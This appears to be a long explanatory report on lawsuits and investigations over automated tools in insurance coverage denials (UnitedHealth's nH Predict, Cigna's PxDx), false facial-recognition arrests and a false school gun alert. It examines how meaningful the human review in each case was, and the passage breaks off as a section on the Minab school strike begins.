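UnitedHealth, the largest health insurer in the United States, faces a lawsuit over how it decides when to stop paying for elderly patients' care in nursing homes. The plaintiffs allege that a model called nH Predict effectively makes these decisions. UnitedHealth says its doctors make them without relying on the model. The dispute resembles the one over Workday's ratings, but here the human reviewer is a licensed doctor, and UnitedHealth had told its customers in writing that clinicians would decide.

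### From a prediction to a denial letter

The case, *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, concerns Medicare Advantage plans. Through these plans, private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the federal health programme mainly for people over 65. After leaving hospital, many patients need a few weeks in a skilled nursing facility, a nursing home that offers daily nursing or rehabilitation. The insurer decides before or during the stay whether to pay. UnitedHealth has used naviHealth, the developer of nH Predict, for this work since July 2019, and bought naviHealth in 2020.

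In their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the plaintiffs allege that nH Predict compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million earlier patients to estimate how long the patient will need care and set a target discharge date. A case manager, whom naviHealth calls a care coordinator, follows the patient's progress. The plaintiffs allege that the company told employees to keep stays within 1% of the predicted length, and disciplined or dismissed those who deviated. They took the 1% figure from an investigation by the health news site STAT. They say coverage then ends without a thorough assessment by any doctor.

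If the model predicts a stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. A coordinator who had to meet the target for every patient would have no room for judgment. They would have some if only their average had to meet it, because one patient could stay 25 days if another left after 15. But the coordinator would then have a reason unrelated to health to send the second patient home early.

Gene Lokken, who was 91, broke his leg and ankle in May 2022. He could not begin physical therapy until the bones had partly healed. UnitedHealth began covering his care in July and stopped less than three weeks later. It told him that more days in the facility were "not medically necessary", although his therapist had noted weakness and reduced mobility. His family paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died a year later.

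Another plaintiff, Glennette Kell, had pins in her leg and could not walk when UnitedHealth ended her coverage in September 2023. She appealed to an independent review organisation, which ruled for her on September 27, a day after UnitedHealth had issued a second denial. The same organisation upheld a later denial in October, and she paid about $10,000 herself. Kell alleges that she asked after each denial which doctor had made the decision, and that UnitedHealth refused to tell her. If so, she could not identify the doctor whose judgment was supposed to justify the denial.

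### UnitedHealth's account of the doctors' role

UnitedHealth Group gives its side in *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). About 2,000 care coordinators, who are licensed professionals such as nurses and physical therapists, may approve care but not deny it. If a coordinator cannot tell whether more care is necessary, one of about 122 medical directors, who are doctors, reviews the patient's clinical information and decides under Medicare's criteria. nH Predict helps coordinators plan the patient's discharge, such as by arranging home care or ordering safety equipment. UnitedHealth has described the tool as merely "a guide", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*.

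Even if all of this is true, the model could still affect who loses coverage. Coordinators also use it to help decide when to check whether a patient still needs care. At each check, they either approve a longer stay or refer the case to a doctor. If each check carried a 10% risk of wrongly ending a patient's coverage, a patient checked three times would face a risk of 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. A short prediction could therefore lead to more checks, and so to more wrong denials, even if the doctors never saw it.

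There are about 16 coordinators for every medical director. That ratio is hard to interpret without knowing how many cases each doctor decides and how long each case takes. UnitedHealth bases its account on written declarations, and by August 2026 the plaintiffs had not questioned any witnesses under oath.

### The promise in the plan documents

The plaintiffs made seven claims under state law, including insurance bad faith and unfair competition. Judge John Tunheim of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota dismissed five of them in his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) because the Medicare Act overrides most state law on Medicare Advantage plans. He allowed the plaintiffs to proceed with their claims for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith.

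Those two claims survived because they depend on UnitedHealth's own plan documents, in which the company told customers that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about their care. According to the Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*, Tunheim regarded this as a matter of "basic contract principles". A court can compare the company's promise with its practice without ruling on how much care Medicare should cover.

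The court must therefore ask who made the decision, which is separate from whether it was right. If the model made it, UnitedHealth could in principle have broken its promise even to a patient who no longer needed care, whereas a doctor's honest mistake could have denied care to a patient who badly needed it without breaking that promise.

The loose wording may weaken the plaintiffs' case. "Clinical Services Staff" could include the coordinators, so UnitedHealth might have kept its promise even if a nurse made the decision in practice. The wording also doesn't rule out the use of software. The plaintiffs' best argument is that someone who will lose her job for departing from a prediction isn't deciding anything, but to make it they need to prove that the company enforced the 1% target.

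Medicare patients normally have to exhaust their appeals before they can sue. None of the plaintiffs had, but Tunheim waived the requirement. The plaintiffs alleged that UnitedHealth issues a new denial whenever a patient wins an appeal, and pays the few claims that come close to the final stage. If that is true, almost no case could reach a court.

### What UnitedHealth had to disclose

UnitedHealth wanted the parties to begin with only the question of whether it had used nH Predict in place of doctors. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused to limit the evidence to that question. Her *Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, March 9, 2026) required documents from as far back as 2017, two years before UnitedHealth began using the tool, because a change in the company's practices could be evidence of what the tool did.

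| Subject | UnitedHealth had to disclose | Elkins refused to compel |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Its purpose, development and use, and who designed it | Its data, rules, source code and the medical guidelines behind it |
| Employees | Evaluations, pay and discipline of coordinators and medical directors | Disciplinary records of all naviHealth staff |
| Denials | The staff involved in denials for 300 patients | The staff involved in every denial |
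| Money | Documents on buying naviHealth to handle these claims, and the savings it expected | Its general revenue and profits |
| Oversight | Its AI Review Board's work on nH Predict, and government investigations | Internal investigations of its AI tools |
| Facilities | Policies and training for skilled nursing facilities | The same for rehabilitation and long-term acute care hospitals, where it does not use nH Predict |

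The source code is probably less useful for the contract claim than the personnel records. The code might show why the model predicted 17 days, but a performance evaluation could show whether a coordinator got into trouble because a patient stayed for 20. The refusal does, however, make it harder for the plaintiffs to test the predictions' accuracy.

To tell whether doctors judge independently of the predicted discharge date, it would help to know how often they approved more care for patients who had reached it, and which records they opened first. Whether denials cluster around the predicted dates would be less informative. If coordinators use the predictions to schedule their checks, denials would cluster there even if every doctor judged independently.

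Elkins also cited an October 2024 Senate investigation that, she wrote, had confirmed that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The timing suggests a connection, but UnitedHealth adopted the contractor and the tool together, so the increase alone cannot show which was responsible.

UnitedHealth originally had 21 days to comply. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota extended the deadline to April 29, and its *Scheduling Order* (2026) then gave the company until May 6 for some of the material, including the names of staff involved in denials.

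The parties then argued about money. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the plaintiffs say one measure of their loss is what customers overpaid for plans that did not provide the promised review of claims. This theory would help a patient even if a doctor would have ended her coverage anyway, because she still paid for a review she did not get. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026) calls the allegation about nH Predict false and invokes the filed-rate doctrine, which bars some lawsuits challenging prices a regulator has approved.

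On September 1, Elkins let UnitedHealth add this defence without deciding whether it would succeed, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026). She gave the plaintiffs until October 14 to disclose their experts. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed three days after the ruling, again denies that the company set a 1% target or punished employees for missing it. Georgetown Law, which tracks the case, lists another scheduling order on September 18. None of these rulings settles whether the doctors or the model made the decisions. Three plaintiffs have died since their lawyers amended the complaint in April 2024, and their estates have taken their place.

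### What the appeal figures can prove

The plaintiffs allege that nH Predict has a "90% error rate". They base this on their belief that more than 90% of appealed denials are reversed, but they also estimate that only about 0.2% of patients appeal.

Suppose UnitedHealth issues 100,000 denials. At those rates, patients would appeal 200 of them and win 180. Even if every reversal corrected a mistake, we would know only that 180 denials, or 0.18% of the total, were wrong. Nobody would have reviewed the other 99,800, and any number of them could be wrong, so the true error rate could be anywhere between 0.18% and 99.98%.

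Where it falls depends on who appeals. Each row of this table is consistent with 200 appeals and 180 reversals.

| Share of all denials that are wrong | Wrong denials appealed | Right denials appealed | How much likelier an appeal is when the denial is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 180 of 5,000 | 20 of 95,000 | 171 times |
| 20% | 180 of 20,000 | 20 of 80,000 | 36 times |
| 50% | 180 of 50,000 | 20 of 50,000 | 9 times |
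| 90% | 180 of 90,000 | 20 of 10,000 | Equally likely |

The error rate is 90% only if patients are equally likely to appeal whether the denial is right or wrong, which seems unlikely because people with a good case have more reason to appeal. But for the error rate to be 5%, wrongly refused patients would have to appeal 171 times as often as correctly refused patients, which is also hard to believe. The error rate could even be above 90% if the sickest patients have the best cases but are the least able to appeal. The error rate can't be calculated from the reversals alone, but they are a good reason to investigate the denials nobody appealed.

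The figures are also uncertain. The 0.2% comes from a study of insurance sold through the Affordable Care Act's marketplaces, not Medicare Advantage. If patients actually appealed 10% of denials and won 90% of those appeals, at least 9% of all denials would have been wrong, which would rule out the first row of the table.

The plaintiffs weaken their 90% figure by alleging that UnitedHealth usually gives up when an appeal reaches an administrative judge, because a reversal that an insurer doesn't contest is not a finding that it made a mistake. UnitedHealth denies the figure and says it appears to describe the whole Medicare Advantage market. Among the appeals the plaintiffs describe for the first five of them, two succeeded and at least nine failed, though people who won all their appeals would have had less reason to sue.

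nH Predict predicts a number of days, so even a reliable error rate for denials would not be an error rate for the model. To measure how often denials are wrong, independent doctors could review a random sample that included denials that were not appealed. If they reviewed 300 and found 60 wrong, the estimate would be 20%, give or take about 4.5 percentage points. Elkins's order also covers 300 patients, but it provides the names of the staff involved, not a medical review.

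### Cigna's PxDx

A lawsuit against Cigna, another large insurer, involves more striking evidence about doctors' time. NFP's *Court Allows Lawsuit Over AI Use in Benefit Denials to Proceed* (2025) recounts a report by the news organisation ProPublica that Cigna used a system called PxDx to deny more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, with its doctors spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That adds up to about 100 hours, compared with 25,000 hours if they had spent five minutes on each request.

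PxDx is simpler than nH Predict. It checks whether the diagnosis on a claim is one that Cigna accepts for the procedure, and doctors can then reject the mismatches in batches. Cigna has said publicly that the system speeds up payment for common, inexpensive procedures and doesn't deprive anyone of care, because it is used after treatment. In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". Whether it is one hardly matters, because the same objection would apply to a doctor who used a printed list to reject claims in 1.2 seconds each.

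A better defence would be that some refusals need no medical judgment. If a plan never covers a certain test for a certain diagnosis, reading the patient's file would not change the decision. But if the plan covers whatever is medically necessary, the file might contain a second condition that justifies the test, and no doctor could find it in 1.2 seconds.

The latest substantive decision in *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna* is the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Judge Dale Drozd dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits but let the plaintiffs amend them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) explains that he let some plaintiffs pursue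 claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition because Cigna's own requirements called for a human doctor to evaluate the need for care. *Lokken* also went forward because of the insurer's own wording.

Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named, was not among those plaintiffs. Cigna had argued in its *Motion to Dismiss* (2024) that PxDx was not the system that denied her claims. A patient can't easily check this, because only the insurer knows which system handled a claim. Another plaintiff left the case under the *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026). According to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of August 24, two plaintiffs remained, and the court had not yet decided whether they could represent a wider class.

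### Laws that require a clinician's judgment

In April 2023, federal regulators finalised a rule that requires Medicare Advantage plans to follow the coverage rules of traditional Medicare, as Healthcare Dive reported. Insurers must consider the patient's medical history, the treating doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes. A doctor or other health professional with suitable expertise must review a request before the insurer refuses it as medically unnecessary. The regulators' guidance from February 2024 applies to tools like nH Predict. An insurer may use software to predict the length of a stay, but it may not end coverage because of the prediction alone. It must first reassess the patient's condition.

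California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed doctor or another competent health professional, not an AI tool, to deny care as medically unnecessary. Any AI tool an insurer uses in its reviews must take account of the patient's own clinical circumstances and may not rely solely on data about a group.

Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in July 2026, focuses more on how the doctor decides. A medical director must individually review a claim or request before the insurer denies it as medically unnecessary. The director must exercise independent medical judgment and may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source.

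A signature alone should not satisfy any of these laws. It can prove that a qualified person approved the denial, but not that she considered the patient's history or exercised independent judgment. A doctor who signs after 1.2 seconds has almost certainly done neither. It is harder to judge a doctor who spends three minutes on a file, reads the coordinator's summary and agrees with it. She has reviewed the case individually and has not relied "solely" on anyone else, but whether she exercised independent judgment depends on what she would have done if the summary had been wrong. None of the three laws sets a minimum review time or requires a doctor to open particular records, although Colorado has since tried to define meaningful human review in its AI law.

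Better evidence of whether doctors really review the cases would be how long they spend on each file and how often they disagree with the coordinators. A doctor who never disagrees in a thousand cases may have excellent coordinators, but is more likely to be reviewing in name only.

The state laws do little to help the plaintiffs in *Lokken*, because the Medicare Act overrides most state regulation of their plans. The federal rules apply, but patients normally enforce them by appealing one denial at a time, and an appeal can restore a patient's coverage without changing how the insurer handles the next case. The plaintiffs therefore depend on a sentence in UnitedHealth's plan documents, which the company could presumably leave out of future plans.

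## Police action on a false face match and a false gun alert

Police in the United States use software to suggest who a suspect might be, and some schools use it to watch their cameras for guns. In 2025, a Tennessee woman was jailed for more than five months because of a false face match that a detective had looked at and accepted. The same year, armed officers went to a Maryland high school because of a false gun alert, even though three people had rejected the alert within two minutes.

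### Angela Lipps and the fake ID

In the spring of 2025, a woman used a fake military ID to withdraw thousands of dollars from banks around Fargo, North Dakota. An investigator in neighbouring West Fargo ran a facial recognition search, which looks through a large collection of pictures for similar faces. According to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026), the search started from the fake ID and led to a social media photo of Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother. Lipps lived in Tennessee and says she had never been to North Dakota.

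West Fargo's police chief said his department sent the result to Fargo police as "intelligence information", according to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma*. A Fargo detective then compared the banks' surveillance video with Lipps's social media accounts and driver's licence photo. The table shows what happened next, using the police department's dates as reported in Coen's *Woman files $10 million lawsuit against City of Fargo and Police detective* (2026).

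| Date in 2025 | Who | Decision | What they had to go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| By June 2 | West Fargo investigator | Pass on Lipps as a lead | The fake ID and the software's result |
| By June 2 | Fargo detective | Treat her as the suspect | The lead, the video and her photos |
| July 1 | State's attorney (the local prosecutor) | Charge her | The file police sent on June 2 |
| July 1 | Judge | Issue a warrant and authorise extradition | The case as the prosecutor forwarded it |
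| July 14 | US Marshals | Arrest her | The warrant |
| December 23 | Detective and prosecutor | Release her | Her bank records and an interview with her |

The prosecutor and the judge could check whether the file, if accurate, justified an arrest, but the file did not show that Lipps had been in Tennessee, because nobody had asked her. Her lawyers allege that police treated the software's match as enough to charge her. If so, the prosecutor's and judge's approvals added almost no check beyond the detective's own.

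The detective's comparison was also weaker evidence than it seems. The software chooses people because they look like the picture, so anyone who compares the faces is likely to see a resemblance even when the match is wrong. Suppose a detective says "same woman" for 80% of guilty suspects and for 10% of innocent suspects found without the software. If the chance of guilt was 50% before the comparison, "same woman" raises it to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1), or 89%. But if the software picked the innocent suspects for their looks, the detective might say "same woman" for 60% of them. That answer would then raise the chance of guilt only to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.6), or 57%. Automation bias could lower this figure further. Lipps's lawyers say she differed from the woman in the video in build, facial features and tattoos.

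Marshals arrested her at gunpoint while she was looking after a neighbour's children, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) and ABC News. She spent 108 days in jail in Tennessee and then 55 in Fargo, where she could not pay a $100,000 bond. While she was in jail there, Tennessee was also dealing with alleged probation violations from an unrelated earlier case, so Fargo may argue that it did not cause all of the delay.

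Fargo police say they first learned on December 5, 144 days after Lipps's arrest, that she was in custody. She was freed 19 days later because her lawyer had bank records showing that she was making purchases in Tennessee at the time of the crimes. Those records had existed since the spring. The police timeline lists the first interview with her on December 19.

### The chief's explanation and the lawsuit

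In March 2026 Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, said his department did not use facial recognition and "would not have allowed" it in this case. He admitted errors in the investigation but defended the process, pointing out that a prosecutor and a judge had found enough evidence to proceed. He called this "the criminal justice system at work".

A department's refusal to use facial recognition does little good if its detectives can still receive another department's results. A detective given a name as "intelligence information" cannot tell from that phrase that software produced the name, or that it may have produced other names too. Fargo needed a rule about leads it received from other departments, as well as one about its own use of the software.

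Ratanpal reports in *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest* (2026) that Zibolski apologised to the community but not to Lipps, because the investigation was still open. By then, police had arrested someone else. Lipps's lawyer says the city has never stated that she had no part in the fraud. According to the department's timeline, she was released only because the new evidence left her involvement uncertain.

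In September 2026, Lipps sued the city of Fargo and Detective Lucas Heck, who had requested the warrant, for $10 million. She did not sue West Fargo or the software's maker, and does not accuse Heck of running the search himself. Fargo denies all her allegations and has asked the judge to dismiss the case permanently, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026). Zibolski had filed for retirement a few weeks before his press conference. WIVK's *Tennessee Woman Sues Fargo, Former Detective After Wrongful Arrest* (2026) calls Heck a former detective, but there is no public sign that the department disciplined him or anyone else.

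### Nineteen minutes at Kenwood High School

Schools in Baltimore County use Omnilert, a system that searches security camera images for guns. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) describes the procedure for handling its alerts. Trained staff in the school safety department review each alert and either validate or cancel it. They call the police only after validating an alert. Other employees receive the alerts and cancellations "for awareness purposes".

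On October 20, 2025, Taki Allen, 16, was waiting outside Kenwood High School with three other football players after practice. He was holding a bag of Doritos. Omnilert issued an alert at 7:04 pm. By 7:06, the school system's head of safety, a safety manager and a schools liaison from the county police had reviewed and cancelled it.

At 7:17 the principal, who had not noticed the cancellation, reported the alert to the school's police officer, who phoned the local precinct because it was after school hours. The first officer arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon". Police drew their guns, then handcuffed and searched Allen, but found no weapon.

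WMAR-2 News' *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* reports that officers then gathered around the picture from the alert, and several decided that it looked more like a bag than a gun. The image was therefore good enough for the police to recognise the mistake, but they had set out because of a report that described the supposed threat and omitted the cancellation. The police department should have known about the cancellation, since its own liaison had helped to cancel the alert 17 minutes before the first officer arrived.

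In Lawyers' Committee's *Omnilert Litigation*, the students' lawyers allege an earlier failure, in which Omnilert's own human reviewers missed the error and forwarded the image. Their complaint puts the software's confidence at 90%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026).

More careful reviewers might have kept Lipps out of jail, but the school system's careful and fast review at Kenwood did not help Allen.

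### What the inspector general found

Maryland's inspector general for education investigated the Kenwood alert. The Baltimore Banner reports that the alert went to fifteen people, five from the school system and ten from the police. The principal received it as a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The inspector general found that zooming in on a phone could make someone miss the text saying the alert had been cancelled. The principal noticed that text only after speaking to police who had already cleared the grounds.

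On paper, one department decided whether to call the police. In practice, any recipient could call them:

police response = max(validation, call from any recipient)

The result of this formula is the highest value, so the reviewers could prevent the police response by cancelling the alert only if every recipient knew they had cancelled it. In the similar formula for Petrov's refusal, the result was the lowest value, so any one person could have prevented the outcome.

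The risk of a needless police call therefore grows with the number of recipients. Suppose each recipient overlooks a cancellation and calls the police once in every 10,000 cancelled alerts. Over 2,000 cancelled alerts, two recipients would make an average of 0.4 needless calls, while fifteen would make 3. The school system has received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% of them required the police. Since most alerts are cancelled, a cancellation should be at least as easy to see as the alert.

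School officials told the inspector general that administrators were trained in person before the system went live, but they provided no attendance logs, so the inspector general could not confirm this. Staff had held only a few meetings about the alerts and received no individual training. It is therefore hard to tell whether the principal ignored the procedure or had never properly learned it, and how much blame the principal deserves depends considerably on which is true.

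The inspector general recommended that

- the safety office review how many people receive alerts,
- staff use the Omnilert app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees an alert in the same format, and
- the school system train its executives and the county police on the procedure twice a year.

The school system accepted these recommendations. The first two seem more useful than the third, because a well-trained principal could still miss a message that was off the screen. None of them would make the police check whether an alert was still active before setting out, although passing corrections on to the police would have protected Allen.

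The inspector general also concluded that the software had shown no bias, since it responds to moving objects and takes no account of race or gender. But a detector that ignores race can still make more mistakes with dark-skinned people, and only a comparison of false alerts across groups would show whether this one does. Allen's grandfather also asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students, which a finding about the software cannot settle.

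The superintendent said the program "did what it was supposed to do", because it raised an alert for humans to check. The police said their officers had responded appropriately to the information they had. If both are right, the principal is the only person left to blame. That looks somewhat like a moral crumple zone, although the principal had more control than Elish's plant operators. The principal could have waited to report the alert until after reaching the safety office.

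### When a machine's lead justifies an arrest or a stop

Under the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, police need probable cause to arrest someone, which means a fair probability that the person committed a crime. Courts do not define this as a percentage, but it can be less than 50%. To stop someone briefly, police need only reasonable suspicion, which is a lower standard but still requires specific facts.

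The Constitution has no separate rule for leads from software. A court considers everything the officers knew and how reliable it was. A resemblance can contribute to probable cause, as can an eyewitness. But the arithmetic above shows why a court should not count a face match and a later comparison of the same faces as two independent pieces of evidence.

For the Kenwood students, the closest Supreme Court case may be *Florida v. J.L.* (2000). An anonymous caller said that a young man at a bus stop was carrying a gun, and the Court held that the tip alone did not justify stopping and searching him. However, the Court left open whether school officials could act on weaker information. Also, the principal made the Kenwood report, so it was not anonymous.

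In *United States v. Hensley* (1985), the Court held that officers may stop someone based on another department's bulletin if the people who issued it had good grounds. Without such grounds, the stop is unlawful, but the officers who trusted the bulletin may escape personal liability. That reasoning would probably help the officers at Kenwood, unless they had been told of the cancellation or should have recognised the bag before drawing their guns.

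The Court has also been lenient about late corrections. In *Herring v. United States* (2009), officers arrested a man on a warrant that a neighbouring county had withdrawn five months earlier without updating its computer. The justices let prosecutors use the evidence from the search because the mistake was isolated negligence. They suggested they might decide differently if such errors were routine. *Herring* concerned evidence in a criminal trial, not compensation, but it shows why the Kenwood students would want to prove that the schools had no working system for cancellations. The students allege in their complaint that officials introduced the technology "with no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts" (Griffith, 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools*).

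### Who can be made to pay

Section 1983, a federal statute, lets people sue state and local officials who violate their constitutional rights. But judges have absolute immunity for issuing warrants, and prosecutors have it for deciding to bring charges. Lipps can therefore claim damages under section 1983 from only one of the three officials whose approval led to her arrest, the detective.

Qualified immunity protects police officers from personal liability unless they violated a right so clearly established that a reasonable officer would have known the conduct was unlawful. An officer who obtained a warrant has further protection, because a judge agreed there was probable cause. The Supreme Court held in *Malley v. Briggs* (1986) that this protection ends if no reasonably competent officer would have asked for the warrant. It also rejected the idea that the judge's signature automatically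 breaks the causal link between the officer's request and the arrest. That is more favourable to plaintiffs than the Second Circuit's approach in CoreLogic's case, where the landlord's later choices protected CoreLogic.

A city has no qualified immunity, but it is not liable merely because it employs someone who broke the law. Under *Monell* (1978), the plaintiff must show that the city's own policy or custom caused the violation. Poor training can count as a policy if the city was deliberately indifferent to an obvious risk. In *Connick v. Thompson* (2011), the Court said that plaintiffs ordinarily need a pattern of similar violations to prove deliberate indifference.

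Together, these rules can leave a victim without compensation even if the police violated the Constitution. The officer may be immune because no court had ruled on similar facts, and the city may avoid liability because the officer was not following its policy.

Zibolski's statement could help either side in Lipps's case. If the chief would never have allowed facial recognition, Fargo can argue that using it was not city policy. Lipps can reply that a city that objected so strongly to the technology should have taught its detectives what to do with a match from another department. Her complaint alleges that Fargo failed to train and supervise them.

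The Kenwood students sued in a Maryland state court in November 2026. This may help them because Maryland's constitution has its own protection against unlawful searches. Officers do not have qualified immunity from claims under that protection, and local governments can be liable for violations their employees commit at work.

The students also accuse Omnilert of negligence. The company can answer that the school system had corrected the false alert before anyone acted on it, and that the principal's call was a new cause. The students' best reply is probably the inspector general's finding about the phone display. If Omnilert designed its messages so that a user who examined an image could easily miss the cancellation, the company should have expected the principal's mistake. The students are also asking the court to bar the county from using such systems until it has adequate procedures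 for verifying alerts and communicating cancellations.

### What Robert Dillon has to prove

Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman from Fort Myers, Florida, sued in June 2026 over his arrest on suspicion of trying to lure a child from a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles from his home. The account below consists of allegations, mainly from the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed that July.

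An officer photographed a computer screen showing the restaurant's surveillance video. A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, James Walters, ran the images through facial recognition and emailed the Jacksonville Beach investigator, Scott O'Connell. In his notes, O'Connell recorded the result as "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon.

The 93% score measures how similar two faces look to the software, not the chance that they belong to the same person. Florida's shared face database, FACES, held more than 38.5 million pictures in 2022. If one in every million pictures of innocent people scored 93% against the suspect, a search of 38.5 million would find about 38 of them. Even if the culprit's picture also scored 93%, each result would have only about a 1 in 39 chance of being the right one. Walters allegedly did not tell O'Connell how many people the search had returned or how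 they had scored.

O'Connell had a colleague show six photographs to the restaurant's manager, who said she was "100%" sure about Dillon's. This test has the same weakness as the Fargo detective's comparison. The software had chosen Dillon because he resembled the suspect, while the other five photographs showed people who resembled Dillon, so he was likely to look most like the man she remembered. The ACLU counts 15 known wrongful arrests in the United States after false face matches, and says that in more than half of them a witness picked the wrong person from a photo lineup. Detroit and Indiana now forbid arrests based only on a face match followed by a photo lineup.

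To win against O'Connell, Dillon must prove that O'Connell misled the judge, that he did so at least recklessly, and that an accurate application would not have established probable cause. Showing that the investigation was poor is not enough. Recording Law's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Facial Recognition Arrest* (2026) traces Dillon's argument to *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), which allows a challenge to a warrant if the officer knowingly or recklessly included a false statement. Lower courts have extended the rule to facts the officer left out.

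| What the judge read | What O'Connell allegedly knew |
|---|---|
| The software found a "93% match" | The images were poor, and his department treated such results only as leads |
| The manager gave a description similar to the child's | She had been busy and had not heard everything the man said to the child |
| She picked Dillon from photos shown one at a time | She had also seen all six together |
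| Nothing about where Dillon lived | He lived more than 300 miles away, and the manager had called the suspect a "regular customer" |
| Nothing about his cars | Licence plate readers had not recorded either car in the county around that date |
| Nothing about his response | He had denied it by phone and described a scar from his hairline to his nose |

The omitted denial and plate-reader result matter less, because guilty people also deny crimes and a plate reader can miss a car. O'Connell's lawyers could also argue that a confident witness is enough for probable cause. The most important omission is the description of the man as a "regular customer", because the manager was confident from having seen him several times before. A man who often ate there was very unlikely to live 300 miles away, so the judge would have had good reason to doubt her identification.

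Recklessness may be easiest to prove for the plate-reader search, since O'Connell requested it himself. It is harder to prove for the phone call because O'Connell made no record of it. Dillon says he later called two police departments to ask about it, and any record of those calls would support his account.

Qualified immunity may protect O'Connell less than one might expect in a case about new technology, because Dillon's main claim is that an officer misled a judge. The rule against that is much older than police facial recognition.

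Walters was less directly involved in the arrest. He did not apply for the warrant, and he can say that he supplied a lead for someone else to investigate. The ACLU answers that he knew his office did not treat these results as identifications, yet called this one a 93% match and gave no warning. The email should show whether he gave one.

The agencies have placed responsibility on one another. The deputy who arrested Dillon told him "it's all Jacksonville". Jacksonville Beach police said the decision to go ahead with a warrant was "solely" the prosecutors'. The Jacksonville sheriff, whose office had run the search, said he would throw out anyone who offered him a face match as probable cause. The sheriff's office in Pinellas County, which runs FACES, said the results "are never 'matches'" and that the Jacksonville Beach officer had been wrong. The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful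 Arrest* (2026) announced that Dillon was also suing the Pinellas sheriff, but the July complaint no longer names the sheriff.

The claim against the city of Jacksonville Beach depends on its written policy, which directed officers to act on the department's "own identity determination" and not solely on the software, but did not explain what that required. The ACLU argues that an officer could reasonably think a photo lineup was enough. It also says the department failed to train officers about lookalikes. Most of the earlier wrongful arrests it cites happened in other cities, so the judge may find that they do not prove a pattern in Jacksonville Beach. Alternatively, the ACLU argues that the risk was obvious to anyone who understood that the software searches for similar faces.

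The more Officer O'Connell seems to have followed a vague policy in good faith, the stronger Dillon's case against the city and the weaker his case against O'Connell. If O'Connell deliberately hid evidence, the city can argue that no training would have stopped him. Dillon can make both claims at this stage, and both could be partly true, since a supervisor required to read the whole file might have caught the omissions whatever O'Connell's motive. The ACLU says that no supervisor reviewed the application and that the department promoted O'Connell to corporal less than six weeks after prosecutors dropped the charges.

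## The Minab school strike and an outdated target record

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, American missiles destroyed a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. US intelligence still listed the building as part of the military base next door, although a wall had separated the two for about ten years. By October 2026 the US government had neither formally accepted responsibility nor published its investigation, so most details of the decision come from anonymous officials who spoke to reporters.

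### The strike and the death toll

Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian deaths in war, found that at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school late that morning. Teachers had just heard that war had begun and were phoning parents to ask them to collect their children, but many families had half an hour or less to get there. According to a Red Crescent doctor, staff moved some pupils to the prayer room after the first missile hit, and the second missile hit that room.

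Airwars has identified 157 of the dead by name and puts the total at 157 to 168, including 123 to 125 children. In April, Minab's prosecutor lowered the official count from 168 to 156, listing 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old fetus. Higher totals still circulate, including 168 children and 14 adults reported by Iranian state media and 175 dead in an October letter from members of Congress, published by the Office of Rep. Crow (2026). The lists of names seem more reliable than these totals, especially since Airwars looked for independent sources for each name on the prosecutor's list.

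President Trump at first blamed Iran, but weapons experts identified the fragments as parts of a Tomahawk, a missile that only the United States is known to have used in this war. Admiral Brad Cooper, who runs American operations in the Middle East as head of US Central Command, told Congress in May that the incident "correlated with a US strike". In the same answer, he described the school as "an active IRGC base", referring to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps.

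### From the site record to the launch

The building once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard naval base. Satellite images analysed by The Washington Post (2026) show that the site gained separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016, and an outdoor play area appears on Google Earth as early as 2017. Reuters found that the school had a website with dozens of photographs of its pupils. *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (Amnesty International, 2026) includes a satellite image, taken three months before the strike, that shows people standing in front of the walled-off school.

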